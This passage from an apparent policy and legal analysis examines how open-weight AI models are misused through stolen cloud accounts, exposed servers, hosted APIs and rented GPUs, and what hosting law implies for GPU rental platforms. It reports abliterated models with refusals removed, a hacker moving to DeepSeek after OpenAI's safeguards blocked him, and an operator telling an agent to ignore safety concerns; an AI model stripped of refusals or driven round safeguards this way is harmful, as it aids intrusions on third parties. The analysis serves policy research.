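Measuring such a low rate takes a lot of data. If a classifier makes no mistakes in n harmless sessions, researchers can be 95% confident that its true false-alarm rate is below about 3 ÷ n. Showing a rate below 0.01% would therefore take at least

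3 ÷ 0.0001 = 30,000 harmless sessions

which is more than twenty times the number of runs that Rahman and Tajdari recorded. At ten minutes each, the sessions would take 5,000 hours and cost about $212,000 at Runpod's price. A platform could collect them much more cheaply from customers who agreed to take part, and could add readings from machines that victims or the police had already linked to abuse.

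If the classifier caught most of the harmful sessions at that rate, platforms could look for misuse without reading anyone's prompts. If it did no better than chance on the matched tasks, collecting more telemetry would not help, and platforms would have to rely on knowing their customers, watching outgoing traffic for attacks and acting on complaints.

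## Where misuse of open-weight models gets its computing power

Checking customers and monitoring their traffic can only affect people who rent GPUs from a platform. Someone who wants to misuse an open-weight model can also run it at home, use another company's hosted API, break into another organisation's cloud account, or find a server whose owner left it open to the internet. If most misusers do one of these things, requiring GPU rental platforms to carry out these checks will achieve little, however well they do them.

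Security researchers have published enough cases to sort them by source of computing power. None of the main cases involved a misuser simply opening an account and paying for GPUs, but there are good reasons to treat that result with caution.

### Stolen cloud accounts

The clearest report of someone running an open-weight model out of AI companies' sight is in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published on 8 September 2026. Google's researchers suspect that UNC6508, an espionage group linked to China, broke into organisations' cloud systems and ran an open-weight model there. The Hacker News explains in *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) that doing so would keep the group's prompts away from the companies that monitor commercial models.

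Google has traced the group's attacks on North American medical, academic and military research organisations back to 2023. Some victims took more than a year to notice, according to Ticong's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (2026). Ticong adds that research organisations already use a lot of computing power, so they may overlook an extra AI model.

An identity check would not have stopped UNC6508, because the cloud company's customer was the victim, presumably a real organisation that would have passed.

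Google's report also covers an April intrusion in which an attacker used an exposed GitHub access token to start powerful GPU machines at the victim's expense, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). The intruder also switched on the victim's paid AI services and asked for a higher GPU limit, according to Mitchell's *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (2026). Neither article reports that the intruder ran an open-weight model.

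The request for a higher limit gave the cloud company a chance to catch the intruder. Before raising a limit, a platform could phone the customer on the number given at sign-up, without needing to know anything about the model.

Theft of this kind has become a business, which Google's researchers call LLMJacking. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026), published with Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, describes criminals who break into cloud accounts and use AI models at the victims' expense. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) reports that some victims were charged more than $100,000 in a day and that bills reached $1 million in some attacks. It also describes Jet Night, a service that sells supposedly unlimited access to the most advanced models for about $60 a month. One of Jet Night's suppliers used stolen keys to make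 more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million.

At Runpod's price for eight H200s, the same money would pay for

$1,000,000 ÷ $42.32 ≈ 23,600 hours

or about two years and eight months on a machine that can run GLM-5.3. The buyers seem mainly to want closed models that they can't download, so much of this theft has little to do with open weights. But Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, quotes the researchers as including "GPU hardware provisioning" among the criminals' methods, so some of them do start GPU machines.

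Platforms could make these thefts harder by protecting accounts better. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that in several incidents the victim had never switched on the AI services that the intruders used. The researchers recommend spending caps, limits for each model and login methods that resist phishing. A platform could make these protections the default, and hold the first large GPU order on an old account until the customer confirms it. These measures would help in more of the published cases than checking customers' passports would.

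### Servers left open to the internet

Some people can use others' computing power without stealing a password. Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models on one's own hardware, and many of its users leave the server reachable from the internet without a login. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) reports that researchers have counted roughly 175,000 exposed Ollama servers in more than 130 countries.

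Clark's team at the security company Sysdig watched someone use one of these servers on 12 June 2026. For about eight and a half hours, a program prompted the model for instructions at each stage of a break-in. The same person came back two days later. The program requested at least seven models by name, four of them open-weight, including an abliterated version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters.

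All the targets were on private networks, and some were practice sites the person had apparently built. Clark thinks the person was developing an attack tool but accepts that the tool could have a legitimate use. The person was clearly taking someone else's computing power, but it is uncertain whether they intended any further harm.

Zenity Labs, the research arm of another security company, put decoy servers online and caught three people connecting hacking tools or similar software to them between March and May 2026. One person directed an AI agent at a real French auction site and repeated the command until the decoy blocked the attempt. Another loaded 150 hacking tools but named no target. The third told an agent to ignore safety concerns while it reverse-engineered websites' code.

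The largest number in this field also came from decoys. Cohen and Fogel (2026) reported in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* that decoys run by their company, Pillar Security, recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. The campaign's organisers resold access to more than 30 AI providers at 40% to 60% below the official price, according to Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*.

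The 35,000 figure is a count of visits to decoys, not of victims or harmful requests. Hackread also reports that by late January, 60% of the attacks were attempts to find openings in the software that connects AI systems to companies' internal files, so many of the visitors may have wanted data more than computing power.

If an exposed server runs on a rented machine, the platform can test from outside whether the server accepts requests from anyone, and warn the customer if it does. This doesn't involve reading any prompts, and it would protect both the customer and other people.

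Sysdig's case also shows how a platform that watches outgoing traffic could miss an attack. The model ran on one machine while the hacking program ran elsewhere, on home internet connections in India. The model's machine only received text and sent replies, so anyone watching its traffic would have seen no connection to a target. A renter could split the work the same way. If a hospital then traced the attack through its logs, it would find the machine that ran the hacking program, and the GPU rental platform might never hear about it.

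### Hosted APIs

People can use an open-weight model without owning or renting a GPU if a company offers it through an API. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a Chinese-speaking hacker who used a DeepSeek model to look for vulnerable systems and choose attacks. In one session, on 7 May 2026, the researchers found no instructions from the hacker after the first.

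The AI-driven attacks did not succeed. Working by hand, the hacker stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems.

DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, but this hacker reached the model through DeepSeek's own API, so the company received all the hacker's prompts and could have monitored them. The hacker also set up access to Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax models through another hosted service. None of this involved a rented GPU machine, so a duty on companies that rent out machines would not have covered the case.

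The hacker also tried American models. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked requests that broke its rules, and that it had already disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. Unit 42 thinks the hacker probably settled on DeepSeek because it had the weakest safety controls.

A second case is the malware LameHug, also called PROMPTSTEAL, which sends requests to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model through Hugging Face's API. *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* (Fishbein, 2026) describes these requests and attributes them partly to Hugging Face's free tier, which does not ask for a credit card. Joyce's *Recent advances in how threat actors use AI tools* links the malware to the Russian group APT28.

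Sellers' descriptions don't reliably show where a model runs. Xanthorox, an AI tool for hackers, was sold as an independent model, but Google Threat Intelligence Group found in February 2026 that it relied on commercial APIs.

### No published case of ordinary rental

The table sorts these cases by who supplied the computing power. It leaves out the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they ran on closed models.

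| Case | When | Source of computing power | Open-weight model? | Would a check on GPU renters' identities have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNC6508 | Reported September 2026 | Victims' cloud accounts | Yes, Google suspects | No, the customer was the victim |
| Exposed GitHub token | April 2026 | Victim's cloud account | Unknown | No, the customer was the victim |
| Resale of stolen AI access | 2026 | Victims' cloud accounts and API keys | Mostly closed, it seems | No, the customers were the victims |
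| Sysdig's exposed server | June 2026 | Server left open | Yes | No |
| Zenity's three operators | March–May 2026 | Decoys posing as open servers | Unclear | No |
| Operation Bizarre Bazaar | December 2025–January 2026 | Decoys and other people's AI systems | Mixed | No |
| DeepSeek hacking campaign | May 2026 | Hosted APIs | Yes | No |
| LameHug malware | 2025 | Hosted API | Yes | No |

An identity check on GPU renters would have stopped none of the eight cases in the table. A duty to protect customers' accounts might have helped with the first three. The table includes no case in which someone ran the model on their own hardware, though this must happen often, since it is the easiest way to use a small model.

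Nearly all of these cases concern hacking. For sexual images of children and for "nudify" services, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, it is hard to find a case reported by police or a charity that identifies rented GPUs as the source. This may be because prosecutors don't usually need to prove where someone made an image. People can also make such images on a home graphics card.

A nudify website is more likely to rent GPUs, because it has to serve many customers at once, but it could also use a hosted API or someone else's server. Fishbein's team found image-generation servers open to the internet with about 4.3 terabytes of GPU memory in total, as much as 179 RTX 4090s. The San Francisco City Attorney's lawsuit against the owners of nudify websites was about what they offered the public, which a court can judge without knowing whose GPUs produced the pictures.

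### What investigators are likely to miss

Investigators tend to find cases in which somebody notices a theft or makes a mistake. A company that receives a bill for $1 million calls Mandiant. Decoy servers catch people looking for open servers, but can't catch anyone who pays Runpod. Unit 42 learned of the DeepSeek campaign because the hacker's AI agent accidentally put the hacker's files on a public server.

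Researchers who discover an AI-driven attack may not find out where the model ran. When Clark's team investigated another attack in May, it could see what the AI agent did but not where the agent's model was running.

A renter who pays for a private machine leaves none of these traces. The platform has no reason to complain and mostly doesn't check what the renter runs. Fishbein's comparison of five ways to access a model leaves out ordinary GPU rental because it covers how attackers avoid paying.

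An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose there are 1,000 cases of misuse, with these chances of becoming public:

| Source of computing power | Cases | Chance that a case becomes public | Expected public cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen accounts and open servers | 300 | 10% | 30 |
| Hosted APIs | 400 | 5% | 20 |
| Ordinary GPU rental | 200 | 0.2% | 0.4 |
| Home hardware | 100 | 0.2% | 0.2 |

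Ordinary rental accounts for a fifth of the misuse in this example, yet researchers would expect to publish about 50 cases, most likely with none from ordinary rental. The lack of published cases from ordinary rental in the real world is therefore weak evidence that such misuse is rare.

Closed-model developers learn much more about misuse than GPU rental companies do because they can read prompts. Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These involved seven kinds of harm, including fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. Nobody can write a similar report about rented machines, so comparing published cases would make closed models look more dangerous than open-weight ones.

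Weak evidence against misuse on rented GPUs is not evidence that it happens, so it doesn't justify checks on renters. A law that imposes costs on every renter needs some reason to think that a fair number of misusers rent. At the moment, the main reason is that the strongest models are so large that a serious misuser would need a large machine to run them. But the machine can belong to a victim, as the UNC6508 case shows.

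### Altered models on Hugging Face

The supply of altered models is easier to measure than their use. WYSU (2026), a US public radio station, reported that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models by the end of May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. Abliteration had become more common on the site than other ways of removing a model's refusals. An earlier study, *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, examined 8,608 model repositories on Hugging Face to track the spread of altered models.

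After a tenfold increase in about two years, people who want a model without refusals rarely have to make one. The increase doesn't show that misuse rose tenfold, because one popular model can appear many times, in different sizes and file formats, and some entries may have hardly any users. People also download these models for security research, or because they are tired of a model refusing harmless questions.

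Hugging Face could reduce the supply by removing models, but its enforcement has been uneven. The AI news outlet Transformer reported in *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* that the company was hosting models designed to make sexual images of real people without their consent, which its own policies forbid. Hugging Face removed some of the models in the article after Transformer sent it links to them, but left others online.

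The hub failed to act on a precise complaint, which would have been much easier than finding misuse on a rented machine. It could open each model's page and read what the model was for. An abliterated language model is a harder case, because its page may describe it only as a model that won't refuse requests, and the hub has to decide whether that alone justifies removal.

Removing models from a hub would not affect a renter who privately abliterates one (modifies it to suppress its refusals), but the hub can at least take down a model made to generate abusive images without affecting anyone else's work.

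### Moving to home hardware

If platforms began checking renters, some misusers would simply use their own computers. How many could do so depends on which model they need.

Compression greatly reduces the memory a model needs. A common form stores each parameter in half a byte, usually with some loss of quality. The table shows how many RTX 4090 gaming cards, with 24 GB each, would hold each compressed model plus the same 20% for working memory as before. Model sizes are based on half a byte per parameter, except for GLM-5.3, whose size is that of the 465 GB compressed version in vLLM's guide.

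| Model | Parameters | Memory needed | RTX 4090s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, smallest version requested in Sysdig's case | 4 billion | 2.4 GB | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1, version requested in Sysdig's case | 8 billion | 4.8 GB | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 27 billion | 16 GB | 1 |
| Llama 3.3, abliterated | 70 billion | 42 GB | 2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 558 GB | 24 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,680 GB | 70 |

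The first three need no platform. Willison was running the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8 on a laptop in November 2026. The abliterated Llama needs two gaming cards, which an enthusiast may well own. GLM-5.3 needs 24, which almost nobody has at home.

There is a slower way to run GLM-5.3, though. A program can keep the weights in a server's ordinary memory, which costs much less than GPU memory. The model uses only 39 billion parameters for each token, so in compressed form the machine has to read about

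39 × (465 ÷ 753) ≈ 24 GB for each token

A server processor with twelve channels of DDR5 memory can read roughly 460 GB a second, which puts the limit at

460 ÷ 24 ≈ 19 tokens per second

In practice it would be slower, especially with long prompts. Someone asking a few questions about a pathogen could easily tolerate the delay, but it would be harder to tolerate for someone running a hacking agent, which sends one long request after another. The first prompt that Zenity's decoy received from the person targeting the auction site was 140,000 characters long.

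Checks on renters would therefore do more against long hacking campaigns than against a patient person seeking help with a biological weapon. This is unfortunate, since a platform's other signals are also weakest for biological misuse.

The balance between home and rented hardware will keep changing. The largest open-weight models are getting bigger. Moonshot's Kimi K2 had 1 trillion parameters when it came out in July 2025, as Willison noted, and Kimi K3 has almost three times as many. But small models are also improving. Once a 27-billion-parameter model is good enough for a particular crime, checking people who rent large machines does little to prevent that crime.

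### Moving to other hosts

A misuser who still needs a large machine could look for a platform that vets its customers less. Rules the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would cover American platforms and their foreign resellers, but not a foreign company renting out its own GPUs. Some offshore web hosts have long attracted criminals by ignoring complaints, and one of them could start renting out GPUs.

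That would be harder than offering web hosting, however. Eight H200s cost about $256,000 when Solaiman and colleagues priced them in early 2025, and the owner also needs steady customers and a data centre with enough power and cooling. A company with that much invested has more to lose than a web host if Nvidia stops supplying it or a government seizes the machines. Offshore rental would probably cost more and be less reliable, though a well-funded group could accept both.

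Marketplaces are an easier alternative because they spread the hardware among many owners. Private individuals who rent out machines on Vast.ai probably own mostly gaming cards, which run the same models a misuser could run at home. The eight-GPU data-centre machines are more likely to belong to companies, so a rule for marketplaces could start with those machines.

Users can also avoid a provider's checks by going through a middleman. Fishbein describes services that accept cryptocurrency without verifying customers' identities and then pay AI providers on their behalf. The provider's customer is the service, so the provider does not know who is behind the requests. A reseller of GPU time could do the same.

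Theft may also become more attractive. A month of stolen access through Jet Night costs about as much as renting eight H200s from Runpod for 85 minutes, so criminals who care only about price already have a reason to buy it. But the service has had several outages, probably because victims found the break-ins and cancelled their keys. Closed models may also refuse requests that an abliterated model would answer. Mitchell reports that average prices for stolen AI accounts more than doubled in 2026, so stolen access is getting more expensive too.

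Open servers are free to use, but a misuser is limited to the owner's hardware. Three of the four open-weight models requested in Sysdig's case had eight billion parameters or fewer. Someone who needs GLM-5.3 would have to find a very expensive machine left unprotected.

Checks on renters would push some misusers towards weaker models, slower machines or less reliable access, and some would give up. Others would break into cloud accounts and leave the account holders with the bill. A law that required identity checks without requiring better account security could lead to more of these break-ins.

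### Data that would settle the question

The most useful study would trace harms back to the computing power behind them. Police could take a random sample of cases in which a suspect used an open-weight model and record where the model ran. They would have the suspect's devices and payment records, so a paid rental would be as easy to find as a stolen account. The sample would still miss cases that never reach the police, especially in countries where hackers face little risk of arrest.

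Even a small sample would be informative. If none of 30 randomly chosen cases involved ordinary rental, researchers could be 95% confident that its true share among such cases was below about

3 ÷ 30 = 10%

They would need about 385 cases to estimate the share to within five percentage points, whatever the share turned out to be. The eight cases in the table above can't replace either sample because they weren't chosen at random.

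Platforms could provide the missing information in their transparency reports by stating, for each account they close, how large the machine was and whether the account belonged to the misuser, a victim or an invented person. Supporters of checks would have the evidence they lack if a platform had closed many accounts in misusers' own names. If most belonged to victims, money would be better spent on protecting accounts than on checks.

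Researchers could tell whether checks push misuse elsewhere only after some platforms introduced them. They could then compare how complaints changed at those platforms and at platforms without checks, and look for a rise in stolen GPU accounts over the same months. If complaints fell at the first group and rose by the same amount elsewhere, the checks would have moved the misuse without reducing it.

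## What web hosting law implies for GPU platforms

Governments have already decided how far a company must police the customers who use its machines. Web hosts rent out space for other people's websites and store far more material than they could check, some of it illegal. Under roughly the same rules in the US and the EU, a host has no general duty to search its customers' material, but once it learns of something specific and illegal, it usually has to act or risk liability. Lawyers call this conditional protection a safe harbour.

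Like web hosts, GPU rental platforms lease machines, keep account records and can cut a customer off. But hosting law developed around stored items, such as pages and pictures, that a stranger can find and report. A rented GPU mainly processes information, and the harm may occur in a private conversation or through an attack on someone else's network. Courts have barely considered GPU rental, so platforms have to infer their duties from cases about other businesses.

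### Section 230

Until 1996, an American host could be safer from liability if it never looked at what its users posted. In 1991 a federal court decided that the online service CompuServe was not liable for defamatory statements it had not reviewed. In 1995 a New York court treated Prodigy, a rival that moderated its message boards, as a publisher. Congress reversed the Prodigy result with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act.

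Under Section 230, an "interactive computer service" does not count as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It is also protected when it removes objectionable material in good faith, which the section's heading, as reprinted by Mudd Law Offices, calls "Good Samaritan" blocking and screening. A host normally keeps the publisher protection even if it ignores a complaint about a defamatory post.

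A GPU rental platform probably qualifies, because the definition includes services that give multiple users access to a computer server. Its protection against a particular claim is less certain. If a model on a rented machine writes something defamatory, the platform's chips computed the text. But courts generally ask whether a company contributed to what makes the material unlawful, and a platform that supplies processing power for any purpose probably doesn't. A company that runs a managed endpoint has a weaker claim to protection, because it chose the model and its settings. No appeals court appears to have ruled on either situation.

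Section 230 would help a GPU platform less after a cyberattack, because a hospital suing the platform would complain that it kept a machine running for an intruder, not that it published anything. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), a federal appeals court let a woman sue a modelling website for failing to warn her about two men who used it to find rape victims, because her claim did not treat the site as a publisher. The Supreme Court declined to clarify the section's scope in 2023, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2023).

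The section also has exceptions for federal criminal law, intellectual property, communications privacy law and, since 2018, certain sex trafficking claims. It therefore does not protect a platform from federal prosecution over abuse images.

### The copyright safe harbour

Copyright has its own safe harbour, section 512 of the Copyright Act, added in 1998. According to the law professor Tyler Ochoa in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026), a host that wants to qualify must remove infringing material promptly after receiving a proper notice or learning of it in another way. It must also have a policy of terminating repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. It does not have to monitor its service or look for infringement. Courts have held that only knowledge of specific infringing material triggers the duty to remove it, because a duty based on general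 suspicion would force hosts to search.

This safe harbour covers infringement that results from storing material at a user's direction. That describes a renter keeping pirated films on a rented disk. It is much less clear that "storage" includes training a model on pirated books, or generating a copy of a cartoon character, on a rented GPU. A federal appeals court has read the word broadly enough to include a video site's conversion of uploaded files into other formats, but the site converted them so that it could show users the stored files. No court appears to have decided whether the safe harbour covers AI training or inference on a rented machine.

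### Cox v. Sony

In March 2026 the Supreme Court made the copyright safe harbour less important, in a case between record companies and Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers. The record companies had hired a firm, MarkMonitor, to trace pirated songs to internet addresses. According to the Court's *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026), the firm sent Cox 163,148 notices in about two years. Cox sent warnings and suspended accounts, but considered ending a subscriber's service only after 13 notices. In that period it terminated 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

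All nine justices ruled for Cox. Under the majority's test, a provider is liable for contributing to a customer's infringement only if it intended customers to infringe with its service. A copyright owner can prove this in two ways:

- The provider actively encouraged infringement, for example by advertising its service as a way to get pirated music.
- The provider "tailored" the service to infringement, meaning that it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

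A provider is not liable merely because it knows about infringement and does too little to stop it. Failing to qualify for the safe harbour doesn't make it liable either, because the safe harbour is only a defence.

An ordinary GPU rental platform would pass this test easily. It could fail by marketing itself to pirates or by supplying a tool with no lawful use. The second possibility came up in *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, where authors alleged that Nvidia gave customers scripts for downloading a dataset that included pirated books. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) reports that Nvidia compared its AI software to Cox's internet service. In May the judge let the claim proceed because it concerned only the scripts, which plausibly had no other use.

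Many GPU rental platforms offer templates that set up a particular program in one click. Under the reasoning in *Nazemian*, a court could examine a single template and ignore the platform's lawful business as a whole. A template that launches an abliterated language model has lawful uses, such as security research, but one that launches a tool made to download pirated books might have none.

Lawyers disagree about how far *Cox* protects companies other than internet providers. The National Law Review argues that its reasoning extends to cloud computing and web hosting, because the Court wrote about service providers in general. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) also thinks the ruling may indicate how courts will treat cloud platforms. But a specialist quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Cox’s Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners* expected courts to have less sympathy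 for social media and shopping sites that host content.

Hosts also face two kinds of copyright liability that *Cox* did not change. Direct liability applies to a company that itself makes or displays the copy. Vicarious liability applies to a company that profits directly from infringement it has the right and ability to control. Congressional Research Service (2026) gives the example of a venue whose owner was liable for infringing musical performances there. Neither kind requires intent, so Ochoa advises hosts to keep following the notice procedure.

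A GPU rental platform has plenty of control because it can switch off the machine, so a vicarious claim would depend on whether it profits directly from the infringement. Cox avoided vicarious liability because nobody showed that subscribers paid more to infringe. Unlike Cox's monthly subscribers, a renter pays for every hour the machine runs, so a busy pirate service would bring in more money. But an honest renter pays the same rate, so a court might well find no direct profit from the infringement.

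One early ruling suggests that ignoring complaints remains risky. A photographer claimed to have sent Twitter more than 100 notices about specific pictures and received no response. Six days after *Cox*, a federal judge in California let all three copyright claims proceed, noting that Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. The judge had to assume that the photographer's account was true, and another court could find it hard to reconcile the ruling with the Supreme Court's test.

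### A web host that ignored its notices

The closest American precedent for punishing a host is *Louis Vuitton v. Akanoc*. Akanoc rented web space to Chinese retailers of counterfeit handbags and apparently ignored numerous takedown notices. *Ninth Circuit Upholds Web Host's Liability for Counterfeiting Retailers* (Goldman, 2011) reports that a jury awarded Louis Vuitton more than $32 million. The appeals court cut this to $10.8 million but agreed that Akanoc was liable.

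Akanoc argued that the retailers had infringed through their websites, not through its servers. The judges answered that websites cannot exist without servers, and that Akanoc had direct control over the "master switch" that kept the sites online. MSG, a related company that had leased equipment to Akanoc, escaped liability because Louis Vuitton had no evidence that MSG had reasonable means of withdrawing services from the retailers.

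A platform that rents out GPU machines has the same sort of master switch as Akanoc. A company that leases hardware to a smaller cloud and doesn't deal with that cloud's customers is more like MSG. A marketplace such as Vast.ai can close the account, and the host can unplug the machine, so a complaint to either could put the recipient in Akanoc's position.

Other courts have considered how much a company could achieve by withdrawing its service. In *Mon Cheri Bridals v. Cloudflare* (2021), dressmakers sued Cloudflare for providing security and caching services to websites that used their photographs. A federal judge ruled for Cloudflare because deleting its temporary copies would have left the photographs on the websites' own servers. A GPU rental platform could not make the same argument, because switching off a machine stops whatever is running on it, at least until the renter finds another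 machine.

*ALS Scan v. Steadfast Networks* (2020) is more encouraging for a platform with honest renters. Steadfast leased servers to the owner of an image-sharing site. It forwarded complaints about pirated photographs to the owner, who removed the pictures. The appeals court upheld a ruling in Steadfast's favour. A GPU rental platform that forwards a complaint about one abusive end user, and checks that the renter has dealt with it, would be acting much as Steadfast did.

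*Akanoc* may no longer be entirely good law after *Cox*. Justia's *Louis Vuitton Malletier, S.A. v. Akanoc Solutions, Inc., et al* (2011) gives the final damages as $10.5 million for trademark infringement and $300,000 for copyright infringement. The copyright damages rested on a test that the Supreme Court has now rejected. The trademark damages, 97% of the total, rested on a 1982 trademark rule that makes a supplier liable if it continues to serve someone it "knows or has reason to know" is infringing.

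Bernstein, Bannigan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contributory Trademark Infringement After Cox Communications*, expect courts to narrow the trademark rule too. The Supreme Court once described it as stricter on plaintiffs than the copyright rule, but after *Cox* the copyright rule is the stricter one. They also see no reason why the burden on intermediaries should matter less in trademark cases. But only the Supreme Court can overrule its 1982 trademark decision, so they still advise companies to respond promptly to trademark notices.

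Some trademark cases impose more than a duty to answer specific complaints. Courts have held the operators of flea markets and shopping malls liable when they knew in general that stallholders were selling fakes and did nothing. In one case, a landlord had been warned about unnamed subtenants, and the appeals court thought a quick look at 130 booths would not have been too burdensome. To make a similar check, a GPU rental platform would have to look inside each rented machine, which is far more burdensome and intrudes on every renter who has done nothing wrong.

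### Aiding someone else's wrong

Most misuse of open-weight models does not involve copyright or trademarks. When a victim of fraud or hacking sues a company that supplied the wrongdoer, the more relevant case is *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). The family of a man killed in an ISIS attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, alleging that the companies knew ISIS used their services and did too little to stop it.

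In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the companies. It held that someone is liable for aiding a wrong only if they consciously and culpably take part in it to help it succeed. According to Justia's page on the case, the family identified no duty requiring a communications company to drop customers after discovering that they used its service for illicit ends. The justices pointed out that terrorists also use phones and email, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*.

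The case concerned a federal anti-terrorism law, but the Court drew its test from the general law of aiding and abetting, so the ruling would probably also help a GPU platform that rents the same machines to everyone on the same terms. The Court left room for liability where a company supplies a routine service in an unusual way, or sells something so dangerous that supplying it to a known terrorist group would itself be culpable. A platform that promised criminals it would throw away complaints might fall into the first category.

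Taamneh's family also could not connect the companies' services to the nightclub attack. A hospital that reports an ongoing attack from a specific machine can show a much closer connection. In *Cox*, Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed with the result but argued that a supplier's intent can sometimes be inferred from what it knows. Someone who hands over a gun knowing the recipient will shoot a person with it can be liable for aiding the shooting, even without wanting it to happen.

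Cox would have won under that approach as well, because a notice identified only an internet connection. The person sharing music could have been anyone in the household, or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. A GPU rental platform usually knows more, because one account controls the machine, and a KYC check would link that account to a verified name. A platform that checks its customers and then ignores a detailed complaint would find it harder to argue that it didn't know whom it was helping.

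A platform that supplies a reseller may not know which of the reseller's customers is responsible for misuse. Sotomayor compared Cox's similar sales to regional internet providers, which served thousands of users of their own, with a gun maker's sales to middlemen. But her approach had only two votes, and no court appears to have decided whether a GPU rental platform aids an attack by leaving a machine on after a warning.

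### A duty to report but not to look

For sexual images of children, US law adds a duty that doesn't depend on anyone suing. Under section 2258A of the federal criminal code, a provider that gains actual knowledge of an apparent offence must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible, then preserve the contents of the report for a year. The section expressly does not require providers to monitor customers or search for such material.

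The duty applies to remote computing services, so it almost certainly covers GPU rental platforms. A platform with fewer than 100 million monthly users can be fined up to $600,000 for a first knowing and wilful failure, and up to $850,000 for a later one.

The reporting duty covers images, not the models that make them. A computer-generated picture can count if it is indistinguishable from a picture of a real child, although a 2002 Supreme Court decision gives constitutional protection to some images made without any real child. If someone complains only that a model can make abuse images, the platform may have no apparent offence to report. It may still report facts suggesting that an offence is planned or imminent, but it doesn't have to.

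Section 2258A requires a platform to file a report but not to shut down the machine. A platform that left the machine running after reporting it could still be prosecuted under other federal laws if it knowingly helped to distribute the images. The police may sometimes want the platform to delay a shutdown so that they can identify the renter.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 applies one set of hosting rules to all kinds of illegal content. Article 6 protects a host that has no actual knowledge of illegal activity or content, and that quickly removes or disables access to the content once it does. If the claim is for damages, the host must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Article 8 forbids any general obligation to monitor stored information or actively look for illegal activity.

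Other articles require a host to let people submit notices of illegal material electronically, and to give its customer reasons if it restricts their content or account. A host is treated as knowing that material is illegal if a careful host could see this from the notice without a detailed legal examination. Under Article 18, a host that suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety must promptly inform the police or courts.

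The Act defines hosting as storing information provided by a customer at the customer's request, and its preamble gives cloud computing as an example. A platform that rents out a machine with a disk stores the renter's model and files, so it probably counts as a host for that part of the service. It is unclear whether the exemption also covers what the GPU does with those files, and no EU court appears to have ruled on GPU rental. A court could treat the storage and processing as one cloud service, or decide that the exemption covers only stored content.

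The answer matters more for claims over a renter's attack on a third party, which would concern what the machine did, than for the duty to receive notices, since almost every rental includes some storage. Even without the exemption, the platform would be liable only if a rule of national law held a supplier responsible for its customer's attack.

The preamble also recommends directing requests to the company with the technical ability to act against the specific item. For a chatbot on a rented machine, that is usually the renter. A platform could therefore forward a notice about one end user to the renter first, unless the renter appears to be the culprit or the danger is too urgent to wait.

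### Russmedia and personal data

A 2025 judgment showed that the hosting exemption does not protect a company from all claims about its customers' content. Russmedia runs a Romanian marketplace where someone posted an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it.

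The Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) ruled that Russmedia was a controller of the personal data in the advertisement under the GDPR. Russmedia should have identified advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them, and checked that the advertiser was the person shown or had that person's explicit consent. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that neither the older equivalents of Articles 4 to 6 of the DSA nor the ban on general monitoring excused Russmedia from these duties. *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity* (Woods, 2025) examines what the ruling means for intermediary immunity more widely.

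On its face, the Russmedia judgment imposes a duty to check content before anyone complains. A victim of fake nudes might want to use it against a GPU rental platform, but the case would be difficult. Russmedia published the advertisements on its own site, and its terms let it reuse them for its own purposes. A rental platform normally follows the renter's instructions and neither publishes nor reuses the pictures. An analysis on LexBlog warns against overstating the judgment, because Russmedia lost the hosting exemption in its role as a controller of personal data.

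The renter who runs a public image service is a much more likely target than the GPU platform. A platform could move closer to Russmedia's position by displaying renters' images in a public gallery, or by claiming the right to train its own models on them.

### The UK

The UK still has the EU's older hosting exemption in its 2002 regulations, which also require a host to act quickly once it knows about unlawful activity or content. Because the UK has left the EU, it is no longer bound by the ban on general monitoring duties, so Parliament would have more freedom than an EU country's legislature to make platforms scan.

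The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 mainly covers search engines and services where users can encounter one another's content. A renter's image-sharing site could fall under it, but a company that only leases the machine normally would not. UK criminal law treats realistic computer-made images of child sexual abuse much like photographs. In 2025 the government proposed making it an offence to possess or supply an AI model adapted to create such images, which would give a platform grounds to act even if nobody had found an image.

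### A complaint about abuse images

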